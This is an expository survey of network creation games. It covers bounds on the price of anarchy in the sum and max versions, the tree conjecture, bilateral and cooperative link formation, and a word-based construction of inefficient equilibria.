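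If u bought a link to a centre, u could reach the ring nodes around that centre in 2k + 1 steps, and everyone behind them would be at least two steps closer to u. Since u has not bought the link, at most α/2 players are behind each centre's part of the ring. At least n/2 players are beyond the ring, so there are at least n/α centres. More than s players are within k steps of each centre, and the centres are far enough apart that these groups do not overlap. All of these players are within 3k + 3 steps of u, so roughly tripling the distance multiplies the lower bound on the number of players within it by at least n/α.

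The rounds end when some player u has more than half the network within k steps. Every other player must then be within 2k + 2α/n steps of u, because a more distant player would gain by linking to u, which would bring it closer to more than half the network.

With a million players and α = 1,000, every player has more than 500 players within two steps. One round multiplies this number by 1,000, so some player has more than half the network within nine steps, and that player has everyone within 19. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 20, compared with the bound of 64 from the √α argument.

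When α is below n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, each round multiplies the count by more than n^ε, so the count would exceed n after about 1/ε rounds, regardless of n. Demaine and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is at most 4.667 · 3^⌈1/ε⌉ + 8, where ⌈1/ε⌉ is 1/ε rounded up. This bound does not depend on n, but it grows quickly as ε shrinks, from 50 at ε = 1/2 to about 276,000 at ε = 1/10. When α is just below n^0.9, the √α argument gives a smaller upper bound for every network with fewer than about 260 billion players.

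### Link prices close to the number of players

As α approaches n, the multiplier n/α approaches 1 and the rounds stop helping. Demaine and colleagues solve this by moving the ring out to 4k + 1 steps. A link to a centre still brings u within 2k + 1 steps of the ring nodes around it, so it now shortens u's path to each player behind them by at least 2k steps instead of 2. At most α/(2k) players can be behind each centre's part of the ring, so there are at least kn/α centres. Each round now increases the distance to 5k + 1 and multiplies the count by at least kn/α, a factor that grows from round to round.

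At α = n this factor is simply k. Any connected network with more than ten players has more than ten within ten steps of each player, so we can start there:

| Distance k | Players within k steps: more than | Multiplied in the next round by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 51 | 100 | 51 |
| 256 | 5,100 | 256 |
| 1,281 | 1,305,600 | 1,281 |
| 6,406 | 1.67 billion | |

The network has only a million players, fewer than 1,305,600, so the rounds must end at k = 256 or earlier. Some player is then within 4 · 256 + 1 = 1,025 steps of more than half of the network and within 2,052 steps of everyone, so the price of anarchy is at most 2,053. The √α argument gives a slightly lower limit of 2,001. With a billion players and α at a billion, the growth argument gives a limit of 10,253, which is much lower than the 63,246 from the √α argument.

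After j rounds, k is about 5^j, and the count has grown by a factor of at least 5^(0 + 1 + … + (j − 1)), or 5^(j(j − 1)/2). This factor cannot exceed n, so there are at most about √(log₂ n) rounds. The price of anarchy is therefore O(5^√(log₂ n) · log n), usually written as 2^O(√log n). This grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, but faster than any power of log n.

For α above n, the count grows only once k exceeds α/n, so the rounds have to start farther out. Demaine and colleagues start at 12 log₂ n steps, which covers α up to 12n log₂ n. For larger α, Albers and colleagues had already proved that every equilibrium is a tree. The counting also requires every player to be equally important to u. If u exchanged traffic with only a few players, it would gain nothing from a link that brought it closer to thousands of others.

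Faster growth would give a lower limit. *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games* (2009) studies a version in which players can share the price of a link. When α is at most n, each round at least squares the number of players within reach, so about log₂ log₂ n rounds are enough. The price of anarchy is then at most on the order of (log n)^3.33.

In the max game, a similar growth argument also gives a limit of 2^O(√log n), which cannot be improved much. *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (Schlegel, 2026) presents equilibria at α = 1 whose cost relative to the optimum grows as 2^Θ(√log n). OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the construction and the proof. In each network, every player is the same distance R from the node farthest from it, and the cost ratio is more than R/3. The number of players grows quickly with R, from 59,280 at R = 8 to about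 120 million at R = 16. Like the four-player path, these equilibria depend on an exact tie. Some players could buy a link for 1 that reduces their largest distance by 1, so the networks would not be equilibria at any lower link price.

Schlegel points out that the construction does not produce equilibria of the sum game. Demaine and colleagues conjecture that the price of anarchy in that game is at most a constant for every link price. If they are right, the bound from the growth argument is far above the actual loss in large networks with α near n.

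## The price of anarchy at each link price

The bounds in the previous section cover different ranges of the link price, and together with later results they settle most of the sum game. Àlvarez and Messegué narrowed the gap just above α = n in *On the Price of Anarchy for High-Price Links* (2019), and Dippel and Vetta proved that every equilibrium is a tree when α > 2n. As of September 2026, Schlegel still gives 2n as the best threshold.

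In the table, ε is any fixed positive number, and a fixed link price is one that stays the same as n grows.

| Link price α | Price of anarchy | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | Fabrikant and colleagues |
| From 1 to just below 2 | Just under 4/(2 + α), so at most 4/3 | Fabrikant and colleagues |
| Fixed, above 2, not a whole number | Tends to 1 as n grows | Graham and colleagues |
| Fixed whole number, 2 or more | Stays above 1; at most 4 in large networks | Graham and colleagues; Demaine and colleagues |
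| Up to n^(1−ε) | Below a constant that depends on ε | Demaine and colleagues |
| From n^(1−ε) to (1 + ε)n | 2^O(√log n) | Demaine and colleagues |
| From (1 + ε)n to 2n | Below a constant that depends on ε | Àlvarez and Messegué |
| Above 2n | At most about 3.4; every equilibrium is a tree | Dippel and Vetta, with the limits for trees |
| From 12n⌈log₂ n⌉ | Below 1.5 | Albers and colleagues |

The band around α = n is the only range of link prices where no constant upper bound on the price of anarchy has been proven. Demaine and colleagues conjectured that one exists there too, and this is known as the constant price of anarchy conjecture. For a million players at α = n, the best proven upper bound is about 2,000, while the worst known equilibria cost about three times the optimum.

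### Whole-number link prices

At a fixed link price, the result depends on whether α is a whole number. Graham and colleagues analyse a clique in which each player also buys links to α − 1 outer players. At α = 4, each clique player has three outer players attached. If an outer player bought a link to a different clique player, it would be one step closer to that player and the three attached there, reducing its total distance by 4 for a link price of 4. If a clique player dropped a link to another clique player, it would save the price of 4 but be one step farther from that player and the three attached there. Both changes break even, and no other change does better, so the network is an equilibrium.

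Two players in this network are usually 1 step apart, plus 1 for each of them that is an outer player. At α = 4, three quarters of the players are outer players, so the average distance in a large network is about 2.5, compared with 2 in a star. The clique's links add another 1/8 per ordered pair of players. The cost ratio therefore approaches 2.625/2, or about 1.31. For a general whole number α, the same count gives 3/2 − 3/(4α). (Graham and colleagues state this limit with an additional 1/α², but the costs of their network do not add up to that.)

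At α = 4.1, the cost of a link no longer equals what it saves. If each clique player has three outer players, the clique players would drop their links to one another, since each link costs 4.1 and saves only 4. If each has four, the outer players would buy more links, since each new link would save 5.

Graham and colleagues' proof for all other fixed prices above 2 uses the same slack. If a player w is two steps from a player v and owns links to other players who are also two steps from v, w could drop all of those links and link to each of v's neighbours instead. Each dropped link saves α and adds at most ⌊α⌋, the whole-number part of α, to w's distances. When v has few neighbours, w can therefore own only a few such links, which limits both the number of links in the network and the number of pairs more than two steps apart.

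If every player has more than √(n ln n) neighbours, any player could drop all its links, buy √(n ln n) new ones at random, and with positive probability be within two steps of everyone. In an equilibrium no player gains from this change, so no player's cost is much more than 2n, which is about the cost of an outer player in a star.

Graham and colleagues' explicit bound can approach its limit of 1 very slowly. At α = 2.5, it falls below 1.1 only when there are nearly 70 trillion players. Between a few dozen and about 59 billion players, Demaine and colleagues' bound of 4 is stronger.

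### The tree conjecture

Fabrikant and colleagues tried to bound the price of anarchy at high link prices by studying the shape of the equilibria. Their experiments and attempted constructions mostly produced trees, according to Wang's *On Tree Equilibria in Max-Distance Network Creation Games* (2021). They conjectured that above some constant link price A, the same for every number of players, all equilibria are trees. Since tree equilibria cost less than five times the optimum, this would have bounded the price of anarchy by a constant at every link price.

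Albers and colleagues disproved this form of the conjecture. They used finite affine planes to build arbitrarily large equilibria with cycles at every link price between 1 and √n/2. A finite affine plane is an arrangement of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one common line. For any A, √n/2 exceeds A when n is large enough. Unlike the clique with outer players, these equilibria do not depend on a tie that would let players switch strategies at no extra cost.

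The revised conjecture, now called the tree conjecture, is that every equilibrium is a tree when α is above n. The threshold cannot be much lower than n. Five players in a ring, each owning the link to the next player clockwise, form an equilibrium at α = 4, or n − 1. Each pays 4 for its link and 6 for its distances to the others, a total of 10. A player who dropped its link would be at the end of a path and pay 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Moving the link elsewhere would cost at least 10, and adding a second link would raise the cost to 13.

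For larger networks, Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Müller (2018), in *Tree Nash Equilibria in the Network Creation Game*, constructed an equilibrium with cycles for every odd number of players n at α = n − 3. Therefore, no threshold of the form (1 − ε)n can guarantee that every equilibrium above it is a tree.

Albers and colleagues first proved the conjecture for link prices from 12n⌈log₂ n⌉ upward. Mihalák and Schlegel then removed the logarithm by proving it for link prices above 273n. They assumed that some equilibrium has a cycle and looked at a biconnected component, a part of the network with at least three players that stays connected if any one of them is removed. They calculated two bounds on the average number of links per player inside it.

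The upper limit comes from a tree of shortest routes that starts at the player with the lowest total distance. Players in a tree average just under two links each. A player owns at most one of the component's links outside the tree, because otherwise it would gain by replacing them all with a single link to the starting player. The owners of these extra links are also far apart, so there are few of them, and the average stays close to 2. The lower limit holds because players with only two links in the component cannot form long chains, so many players have at least three.

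*On the Constant Price of Anarchy Conjecture* (Àlvarez and Messegué, 2018) gives the figures for the next two improvements. Mamageishvili and colleagues showed that the average is at most 2 + 4n/(α − n) and at least 2 + 1/16. These bounds contradict each other when 4n/(α − n) < 1/16, that is, when α > 65n. Àlvarez and Messegué raised the lower bound to 2 + 1/4, which by the same calculation reduced the threshold to 17n.

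Bilò and Lenzner used a different method to lower the threshold to 4n − 13. They compared pairs of players who could each replace links with a link to the other. *An Improved Bound for the Tree Conjecture in Network Creation Games* (Dippel and Vetta, 2021) refined this analysis and lowered the threshold to 3n − 3. A later proof by Dippel and Vetta combined the study of cycles with a count of links and lowered it to 2n.

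### Why no cycle survives above 2n

Dippel and Vetta's proof starts from a shortest cycle in a supposed equilibrium. Any two players on this cycle are as close along it as they are in the whole network, because a shortcut between them would create a shorter cycle.

The first step, due to Bilò and Lenzner, is to show that each player on the cycle owns exactly one of the cycle's links. Suppose some player v owns both of its links on the cycle. Let u be the owner of a link on the opposite side of the cycle, as far from v as possible. Let D(u) and D(v) be the sums of the distances from u and v, respectively, to all players.

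- Player u could exchange the opposite link for one to v. Nobody's shortest route to v needs the opposite link, so u would reach everyone with at most one step more than v does. Since u has not done this, D(u) ≤ D(v) + n − 1.
- Player v could drop both its links and buy one to u, which saves α. It would then reach everyone with at most one step more than u does. Since v has not done this, D(v) ≤ D(u) + n − 1 − α.

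Adding the two inequalities gives α ≤ 2(n − 1), so no such v exists when α > 2(n − 1). Each player on the cycle owns the link to the next player, as in the ring of five players.

The second step, from Mamageishvili and colleagues, shows that the cycle must be long. Let c be its length. For any given destination, fewer than half of the players on the cycle need their own cycle link to get there by a shortest route, since the others are at least as close going the other way or leaving the cycle. Averaged over all destinations, some player on the cycle needs its link for at most n/2 players. If it dropped the link, it could go round the cycle instead, at most c − 2 steps farther to each of them. In an equilibrium this does not pay, so

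α ≤ (c − 2) · n/2, and therefore c ≥ 2α/n + 2.

Above α = 2n, every cycle has at least seven links.

The contradiction comes from counting link ends in the largest biconnected component. Let h be the number of players in the component and r the one with the lowest total distance. A tree of shortest routes from r uses h − 1 of the component's links. If the component has x other links, it has 2(h − 1) + 2x link ends, because every link has two ends.

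Counting link ends player by player gives a larger number. Everyone in the component has at least two links there, which makes 2h ends. For each extra link, Dippel and Vetta look at its owner and the next two players on the owner's route to r. They show that at least two of these three have a third link in the component, which adds 2x ends in total. Otherwise, one of the players could replace a link with one to r and change its cost by at most n − α/2, which is negative when α > 2n. Some of these groups of three overlap, which takes away at most one end per overlap. There are fewer overlaps than r has links, and r's surplus of links makes up for nearly all of them. The total is still greater than 2(h − 1) + 2x, so the component cannot exist and the network is a tree.

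The long cycles matter in the last step because they keep the owners of extra links away from r and from one another. This argument fails when α is between n and 2n, since a player may own both of its links on a shortest cycle. Mamageishvili and colleagues proved that any cycle in an equilibrium at α ≥ n has at least six links, and that an equilibrium whose shortest cycle has at most ten links can exist only if α is at most 1.3n. Their experiments suggest that the same limit holds for longer cycles. They also showed that the simple changes they consider, in which players on the cycle rearrange only the cycle's own links, are not enough to lower the threshold to n.

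### The band that remains

The price of anarchy can have a constant upper bound even when equilibria are not trees. Àlvarez and Messegué proved that at link prices above (1 + ε)n, a biconnected component of an equilibrium has at most a constant number of players. The rest of the network branches off this component and adds at most 250 to the diameter, so the diameter and the price of anarchy are both bounded by constants. The branches alone push this bound on the price of anarchy above 250, whereas the bound for trees is about 3.4.

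A full proof of the tree conjecture would therefore add little to what is known about the price of anarchy. It would replace large constant bounds with small ones for link prices between n and 2n, but would not improve the bounds for link prices between n^(1−ε) and n, where equilibria with cycles exist.

Researchers hoped that, in that range, equilibria with long distances would have to be very uniform. Lavrov, Loh and Messegué (2017), in *Distance-Uniform Graphs with Large Diameter*, call a network ε-distance-uniform if, for some distance d, every node has all but at most εn of the other nodes at distance exactly d. A large random network is an example. The number of nodes within reach grows by about the same factor with each step, so nearly all of them are reached at the last step, and d is only about log n.

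Alon, Demaine, Hajiaghayi and Leighton had introduced these networks while studying a simpler game in which players can only swap one link for another. They showed how to turn an equilibrium of that game with long distances into a distance-uniform network with a large d, and conjectured that d is always O(log n), which would have limited the diameter of their equilibria to O(log³ n). In *Network Creation Games: Structure vs Anarchy*, Àlvarez and Messegué (2017) found that every equilibrium of the original sum game also gives rise to an almost distance-uniform network when α is below n/C for a constant C above 4.

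Lavrov and colleagues disproved the conjecture about d. For every ε between 1/n and 1/log n, they constructed distance-uniform networks with d as large as 2^Ω(log n / log(1/ε)), which shows that uniformity alone does not keep distances short. They also proved that no distance-uniform network can have a larger d, apart from the constant in the exponent. Schlegel found a way to turn their networks, which are not equilibria, into equilibria of the max game.

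### A game that counts only the farthest player

In the max game, a player pays α for each link it buys, plus its distance to the farthest player. Wang gives two reasons for studying this game: a cautious player may plan for the worst case, and when messages spread in parallel, as on a social network, the time until everyone has received one depends on the distance to the farthest recipient.

Link prices have a different scale in the max game than in the sum game. Dividing all costs in the sum game by n turns the usage cost into an average distance and the link price α into α/n. A link price of 1 in the max game therefore corresponds roughly to a link price of n in the sum game, which is in the middle of the range where the sum game's price of anarchy is unsettled.

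The known upper bounds for the max game also resemble those for the sum game. Wang proved that all equilibria of the max game are trees when α is above 19, improving on the previous threshold of 129, and that these trees cost less than three times the optimum. The proof again uses two bounds on the average number of links per node in a biconnected component. The average must be at least 2.2, but when α is above 19 it must also be below 2.2, so no such component can exist. Schlegel shows that the price of anarchy is constant when α is at most n^(−ε); for instance, it is below 27 when α is at most 1/√n. Between these ranges, the best known upper bound is 2^O(√log n), as in the sum game.

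An OpenAI model found Schlegel's equilibria at α = 1. They show that this limit is nearly exact at that link price and that the price of anarchy can exceed any constant.

### Building the network out of words

The starting point is Lavrov and colleagues' network, whose nodes are words. Choose a word length k and an alphabet. A word may use a letter more than once, but not twice in a row. Two words are neighbours if one of two moves turns one into the other:

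- Change the last letter.
- Take the last two letters, find the longest ending of the word that alternates between them, and swap the two letters throughout that ending. This turns ABCB into ACBC.

With two-letter words, the second move reverses the word. The shortest way from AB to CD takes three moves. Changing the last letter gives AC, reversing the word gives CA, and changing the last letter again gives CD. No shorter way exists because the first letter changes only in a reversal, so C must be in second place before the word is reversed.

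For three letters, the route from ABC to DEF takes seven moves, through ABD, ADB, ADA, DAD, DAE and DEA. The first three moves produce a word that alternates between the old first letter and the new one, the fourth swaps those two letters, and the last three put the other letters in place. Each additional letter doubles the number of moves and adds one, as each additional disk does in the Tower of Hanoi. Two words with no letter in common are therefore exactly d = 2^k − 1 moves apart, which is the maximum distance. If the alphabet is large, most pairs of words have no letter in common, so most distances are equal.

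Schlegel turns this into a network of players in two steps.

1. Make two copies of every word, and link each word in the first copy to its neighbours in the second copy. Every move now also switches copies.
2. Place a new player in the middle of every link. This middle player buys both halves of the link. The word players buy nothing.

For k = 2 the alphabet has 39 letters, which gives 39 · 38 = 1,482 words. The two copies contain 2,964 word players with 56,316 links between them, so there are also 56,316 middle players. The network has 59,280 players and 112,632 links.

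If we count a middle player's letters as those of the two words it connects, the distances between players with no letter in common are as follows:

| Pair | Distance for k = 2 | In general, with R = 2^(k+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two word players in the same copy | 8 | R |
| Two word players in opposite copies | 6 | R − 2 |
| A word player and a middle player | 7 | R − 1 |
| Two middle players | 8 | R |

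The distance in the first row is 8 because the route needs four moves, each crossing two links. Three moves would end in the wrong copy. Players who share letters are never farther apart than the distances in the table, so every player's farthest player is exactly 8 links away.

The second copy makes these largest distances equal. With only one copy, the largest distance would be 7 for a word player and 8 for a middle player. A middle player could then replace its two links with one link to an unrelated word player and still be within 8 steps of everyone, which would lower its cost by 1.

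### Why nobody changes their links

At α = 1 and k = 2, a word player pays 8, all of it for distance. Suppose it buys t ≥ 1 links. If t is more than 8, the links alone cost more than it pays now. Otherwise, the buyer and its new neighbours use at most 9 · 4 = 36 of the 39 letters between them, and two unused letters are enough to write another word. The player for that word in the buyer's own copy was 8 steps from the buyer and is at least 6 steps from each new neighbour, so it is still at least 7 steps from the buyer. The buyer now pays at least t + 7, which is at least the 8 it paid before.

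A middle player pays 2 for its links and 8 for distance, a total of 10. Its alternatives are no cheaper:

- With no links, it is cut off.
- With one link, to any player x, it can again find a player with unused letters who is 8 steps from x, and so 9 steps from itself. It pays at least 1 + 9 = 10.
- With two or more links, some middle player with unused letters is at least 7 steps from every new neighbour. It pays at least 2 + 8 = 10.

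No player can lower its cost, so the network is an equilibrium. The 2,964 word players pay 8 each and the 56,316 middle players pay 10 each, for a total of 586,872. A star with n = 59,280 players costs 3n − 2 = 177,838, so the price of anarchy is at least 3.30.

The same argument works for longer words if the alphabet has 2k(R + 1) + 3 letters, so that some always remain unused. The ratio is always more than R/3.

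| Word length k | Letters | Largest distance R | Players | Cost relative to a star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 8 | 59,280 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 105 | 16 | 120,382,080 | 5.99 |
| 4 | 267 | 32 | about 1.35 trillion | 11.33 |

Each additional letter doubles the distances but multiplies the number of players by thousands. The alphabet grows roughly as 2^k and a word has k letters, so n grows roughly as 2^(k²), while R is 2^(k+1). In terms of n, the ratio is about 2^√(log₂ n). The known upper bound has the same form, but its exponent is 2√(log₂ n), and Schlegel does not settle which is closer to the truth. The ratio grows slowly in practice. At this link price, the construction needs more than a trillion players to reach a ratio above 10.

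### An equilibrium at a single price

Below α = 1 these networks are no longer equilibria, because each word player could reduce its largest distance by 1 by adding a link to any word player in the opposite copy. The k = 2 network is also not an equilibrium above α = 1, because a middle player could lower its cost from 2α + 8 to α + 9 by replacing its two links with one link to an unrelated word player. Schlegel leaves open whether the price of anarchy is unbounded at any other link price in the max game.

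The construction works in the max game because a single player who remains far away is enough to make a new link worthless or an old one worth keeping. It fails in the sum game, where one distant player among thousands hardly matters. In the k = 2 network at the corresponding price, α = n = 59,280, a middle player who made the same exchange in the sum game would save 59,280 on links and add less than 40,000 to its total distance.

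The constant price of anarchy conjecture for the sum game is therefore still open. Schlegel considers the most important remaining question to be whether the ratio can grow without bound when α is a constant multiple of n. The growth argument gives the same kind of bound in both games, and that bound is nearly tight in the max game, so a proof of the conjecture would have to use a property that holds for sums of distances but not for largest distances.

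## Links that need the agreement of both ends

Every bound so far assumes that a player can buy a link to any other player without that player's consent. Internet providers often can't, because peering (exchanging traffic directly) requires both providers to agree and has costs for both. Corbo and Parkes (2005) adapted the network creation game to this case in *The price of selfish behavior in bilateral network formation*.

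In the bilateral game, each player names the players it wants to link to. A link forms only if both ends name each other, and each end then pays α, so the link costs 2α in total. Either end can drop the link without the other's consent. The clique is optimal when α < 1, and the star is optimal when α ≥ 1. With n players, the star's total cost is 2(n − 1)(α + n − 1).

The conflict that arose for unilateral links priced between 1 and 2 disappears. In a star, a link between two outer players saves each of them one step and costs each α, so the link benefits them exactly when it benefits the group. The price of stability is 1 at every link price.

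### Why Nash equilibrium fails

If no player names any other, a player who switches to naming someone still gets no link, because the other end hasn't agreed. The empty network is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, as Demaine and colleagues point out, and its cost is infinite.

Nash equilibria can be very inefficient even when the network is connected. *The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation* (Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player gains by dropping a single link. Every tree qualifies at every link price, since dropping a link disconnects the network. With 100 players and a link price of α = 5, a path is a Nash equilibrium that costs about 16 times as much as the star.

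Corbo and Parkes instead used pairwise stability, which Jackson and Wolinsky had introduced. A network is pairwise stable if no player gains by dropping one link and no two players both gain by adding the link between them.

Letting players drop several links at once would not change which networks are stable here. Each of a player's shortest routes starts with one of the player's links. Dropping that link along with others lengthens the route at least as much as dropping it alone. The joint loss is therefore at least the sum of the separate losses, so if dropping several links benefits the player, dropping some single one of them does too. This is not true of every network game. *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation* (Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç, 2009) gives conditions under which allowing players to drop several links, rather than one, leaves the stable networks unchanged.

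### A link worth having that one end refuses

The price of anarchy under pairwise stability is Θ(√α) for α up to n and Θ(n/√α) for larger α. Corbo and Parkes proved the upper bound, and Demaine and colleagues later found stable networks that match it.

The shortcut argument still works for the upper bound because both ends of a shortcut save at least as much as the argument requires, so the diameter is again at most √(4α + 1).

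The argument of Albers and colleagues then turns distances into costs. Here players only need to consider dropping their links outside the tree of shortest routes from a player r. When Friedrich and colleagues add up the resulting inequalities, they get

cost ÷ optimum ≤ (α + D(r)) / (α + n − 1),

where D(r) is the sum of r's distances, at most about 2√α · n. Below α = n, the denominator is roughly n and the limit grows like √α. Above n, the price of the links dominates both networks, and the limit falls like n/√α.

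A tree with 11 players shows how a stable network can be wasteful. Five arms of two players each are attached to a centre, and α = 5. An outer player who linked to the centre would pay 5 and save 9, by coming one step closer to the centre and to the eight players on the other arms. The centre would also pay 5 but save only 1, so it refuses. The link would have reduced the group's total distance cost by 18, for a combined price of 10. No other unlinked pair would agree to a link, so the network is stable. It costs 380, compared with 300 for the star. With unilateral links, the outer player would buy the link.

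Demaine and colleagues use the same shape with k arms of d players. Any new link brings the end nearer the centre closer only to the d players on the other end's arm, and by at most 2d steps each. The tree is therefore stable whenever α > 2d². With a million players and α = 500, the arms can be 15 players long, and the tree costs about 8 times as much as the star. With unilateral links at the same α, no equilibrium costs more than 6 times the optimum.

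Corbo and Parkes's experiments, which looked at the average stable network rather than the worst one, found that it was relatively cheaper with bilateral links when the link price was low, and more expensive when it was high. Friedrich and colleagues found a stable network of the unilateral game that is not stable in the bilateral one, contrary to Corbo and Parkes's claim that all of them stay stable. A player who used a link for free in the unilateral game has to pay for it in the bilateral one, and may prefer to drop it.

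### Adding cooperation one step at a time

Under pairwise stability, two players can cooperate only to add one link. Friedrich and colleagues asked how much more cooperation it takes to get good networks. Their bounds for small coalitions cover only trees, and it is not known whether they extend to other networks. This restriction matters because a ring of n players can be stable against coalitions of any size at some link prices of order n², which also means that no version of the tree conjecture can hold for bilateral links.

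The smallest addition to the moves allowed under pairwise stability is a joint swap, in which a player u replaces its link to v with one to w. Both u and w must gain, but v's consent isn't needed. For example, a tree with ten arms of three players each, joined at a central player, is pairwise stable at α = 20. The centre could swap its link to the first player on an arm for a link to the second. It would pay the same for links and be one step further from one player but one step closer to two. The second player would pay 20 for an extra link, but its total distance would fall by 28 because it would be one step closer to the centre and to the 27 players on the other arms. Both would gain, so the tree isn't stable when joint swaps are allowed.

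A tree that is stable against swaps costs at most 2 + 2 log₂ α times the optimum. Each branch must be attached close to its own centroid, because otherwise its parent would swap its link to the centroid. Branches therefore shrink quickly with distance from the root. Trees built from binary trees, whose branches are already balanced, reach a cost ratio of order log α, so the price of anarchy on trees is Θ(log α). It remains Θ(log α) if players can also add and drop single links, and even if any two players can rearrange their links together.

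Friedrich and colleagues also let one player drop and add any number of links at once, provided that every new neighbour gains. The resulting equilibrium is the closest bilateral counterpart of Nash equilibrium. The ratio is still of order log α when α is above n^(1/2+ε), but for α up to √n it is at most 4 in trees with more than 15 players. When α is that low, a remote player can add many links and offer the centre a shorter route to many players instead of only to itself.

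With coalitions of three, no stable tree costs more than 25 times the optimum at any link price. Suppose two long branches leave the same node. Let z and z′ be players far out on the two branches, and let x be partway along the first. Player x drops its link to the next player outwards and links to z, and z also links to z′. Both z and z′ come close enough to the centre to make their new links worth the price. Player x has as many links as before, but it is now farther from the players just beyond it and closer to those on the other branch. If this leaves x worse off, the mirror-image change benefits the corresponding player on the other branch. A stable tree can therefore have at most one long branch below each node.

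A strong equilibrium withstands coalitions of any size: no group can change its links so that every member gains. Here the bounds cover all networks. Draw any other network on the same players. If everyone paid less in it, they would all move there, so someone in the strong equilibrium pays no more than the worst-off player in the drawing. By the inequality above, one player with a low cost is enough to limit the cost of the whole network. Friedrich and colleagues draw trees that spread the cost evenly, which gives a limit of 5 when α ≥ n log₂ n and of 3 + 2/ε when α ≤ n^(1−ε). In between, their limit grows slightly more slowly than log n. They conjecture a constant there too, but they also proved that this method can't produce one at α = n. (When links differ in length, cooperation helps only if no direct link is longer than a detour, according to Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand (2025),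 in *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation*.)

### Coalitions with unilateral links

In *Strong price of anarchy*, Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2009) had studied coalitions in the original game and proved that a strong equilibrium costs at most twice the optimum when α ≥ 2. Suppose every player who owns a link has distances adding up to more than 3n − 5. These owners could rebuild the network together, each buying a link to one chosen player and using any links they have left to attach the remaining players to themselves. Nobody would buy more links than before, and each owner's distances would add up to at most 3n − 5, so all of them would gain. In a strong equilibrium, some owner must therefore already have distances adding up to at most 3n − 5, which limits the total cost.

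The exact worst-case ratio lies between 3/2 and 2. *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games* (Janus and de Keijzer, 2017) constructs strong equilibria at α = 2n in which nearly all pairs of players are four steps apart, compared with two in the optimal network. Links cost about 2n² in both networks, but distances add up to about 4n² in the equilibrium and 2n² in the optimum, so the ratio approaches 3/2. Friedrich et al. and Gawendowicz et al. both cite 3/2 as an upper bound, but Janus and de Keijzer proved it as a lower bound.

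For α between 1 and 2, no strong equilibrium exists with five or more players, and with four the only one is the cycle in which each player owns one link. Three players with no links among them can form a triangle in which each buys one link. Each pays α, which is less than 2, and saves 2 by moving one step closer to each of the other two. Andelman and colleagues showed, for seven or more players, that any network safe from coalitions of three would need so many links that some owner would gain by dropping one. Bilateral links avoid this problem because each member of the triangle would have to pay 2α to save 2, which is no gain when α is at least 1.

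### Paying for a share of any link

In the 11-player tree, the other players would have gained from the link that the centre refused, but they could not help pay for it. *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games* lets players offer money towards any link, including one between two other players, and the link exists once the offers cover its price. If the link to the centre costs 10 in total, the outer player can offer up to 9 and the nine players who would be closer to the outer player can offer up to 1 each, which is more than enough.

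The matching concept, collaborative equilibrium, requires that no group gains by changing its payments for any single link. The earlier bound of order (log n)^3.33 for α up to n applies to these equilibria, and *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games* also proves a bound of a fixed power of log n for higher link prices. These bounds describe growth in very large networks and are of little practical use. For a million players, (log₂ n)^3.33 is about 21,000, before any constant factor.

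Players can reach such an equilibrium by bidding on one link at a time. Each change lowers the total cost, so the bidding must eventually stop. Checking whether a network is a strong equilibrium is NP-hard in this game.

### Smaller moves

Concepts weaker than Nash equilibrium are also worth studying because best responses can be hard to compute. In a game with 30 players, each player has at most 239 ways to add, drop or swap a single link, but more than 500 million possible sets of links to choose from. Àlvarez and Fernàndez (2012), in *Network Formation*, found that choosing a best response is NP-complete in a game where the players at the two ends of a link also pay each other. They therefore let a player break, reprice or request one contract per round, and showed that the network settles into a stable state under natural assumptions about the payments.

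Little may be lost by considering only single changes. Friedrich and colleagues report that in the unilateral game, a network that withstands single changes is already close to a Nash equilibrium, since no player could reduce its cost to less than a third of its current level by any rearrangement of its links. A tree that withstands single changes is exactly a Nash equilibrium.

*Basic Network Creation Games*, by Alon, Demaine and colleagues, goes further and removes the link price altogether. Stability in its swap game is weaker than Nash equilibrium in that it considers only one swap at a time, but stronger in that players can also swap links that someone else bought. An upper bound proved for a weaker concept is more useful because it also covers every network that is stable in a stricter sense.

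### Choosing the concept

The table applies the different rules to a game with one million players and α = 1,000,000. Some bounds are lower than the general ones above because they come from putting these values into the proofs.

| Links | Who can change them together | Networks covered | Worst stable network ÷ optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One player | All | At most about 2,000; worst known about 3 |
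| Unilateral | Any coalition | All | At most 2 |
| Bilateral | One player | All | Infinite |
| Bilateral | Two players, to add one link | All | Between about 177 and 1,001 |
| Bilateral | Two players, to add or swap one link | Trees | At most about 31 |
| Bilateral | Three players | Trees | At most about 8.5 |
| Bilateral | Any coalition | All | At most about 11 |

The choice of equilibrium concept depends first on whether one party can build a link alone. Kliemann, who also studies both kinds of link in networks that can fail, uses Nash equilibrium for unilateral links and pairwise concepts for bilateral ones. For bilateral links, the choice also depends on what the parties can settle in a single negotiation. If two providers can only agree on a new connection or end an old one, pairwise stability fits. If a contract can make a new connection conditional on ending another, the model should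 include swaps. Friedrich and colleagues advise designers of such contracts to allow swaps or three-way deals, which are much easier to arrange than changes by large coalitions.

Assuming too much cooperation makes the loss look smaller than it is. The modelled network may also never settle, since Janus and de Keijzer found that at every link price there are games in which coalitions can cycle endlessly through profitable changes. Assuming too little cooperation makes the loss look larger than it is. If providers routinely negotiate in threes, an analyst who used pairwise stability would count the long-armed tree, at 177 times the optimum, as a possible outcome, even though three of its players could all gain by agreeing on a change.

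## Links of different lengths and links open only at certain times

In the games so far, every link has the same length and is always open. But some cables in a fibre network are much longer than others, and an airline connection is useless if it leaves before the passenger arrives. Without these assumptions, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the link price or the number of players.

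### Paying for links by length

Bilò, Friedrich and colleagues (2019), in *Geometric Network Creation Games*, give each pair of players a length for the link between them. A link costs its buyer α times its length, and the length of a route is the sum of the lengths of its links:

cost(v) = α · (total length of the links v buys) + Σ d(v, w).

If all lengths are 1, this is the original game.

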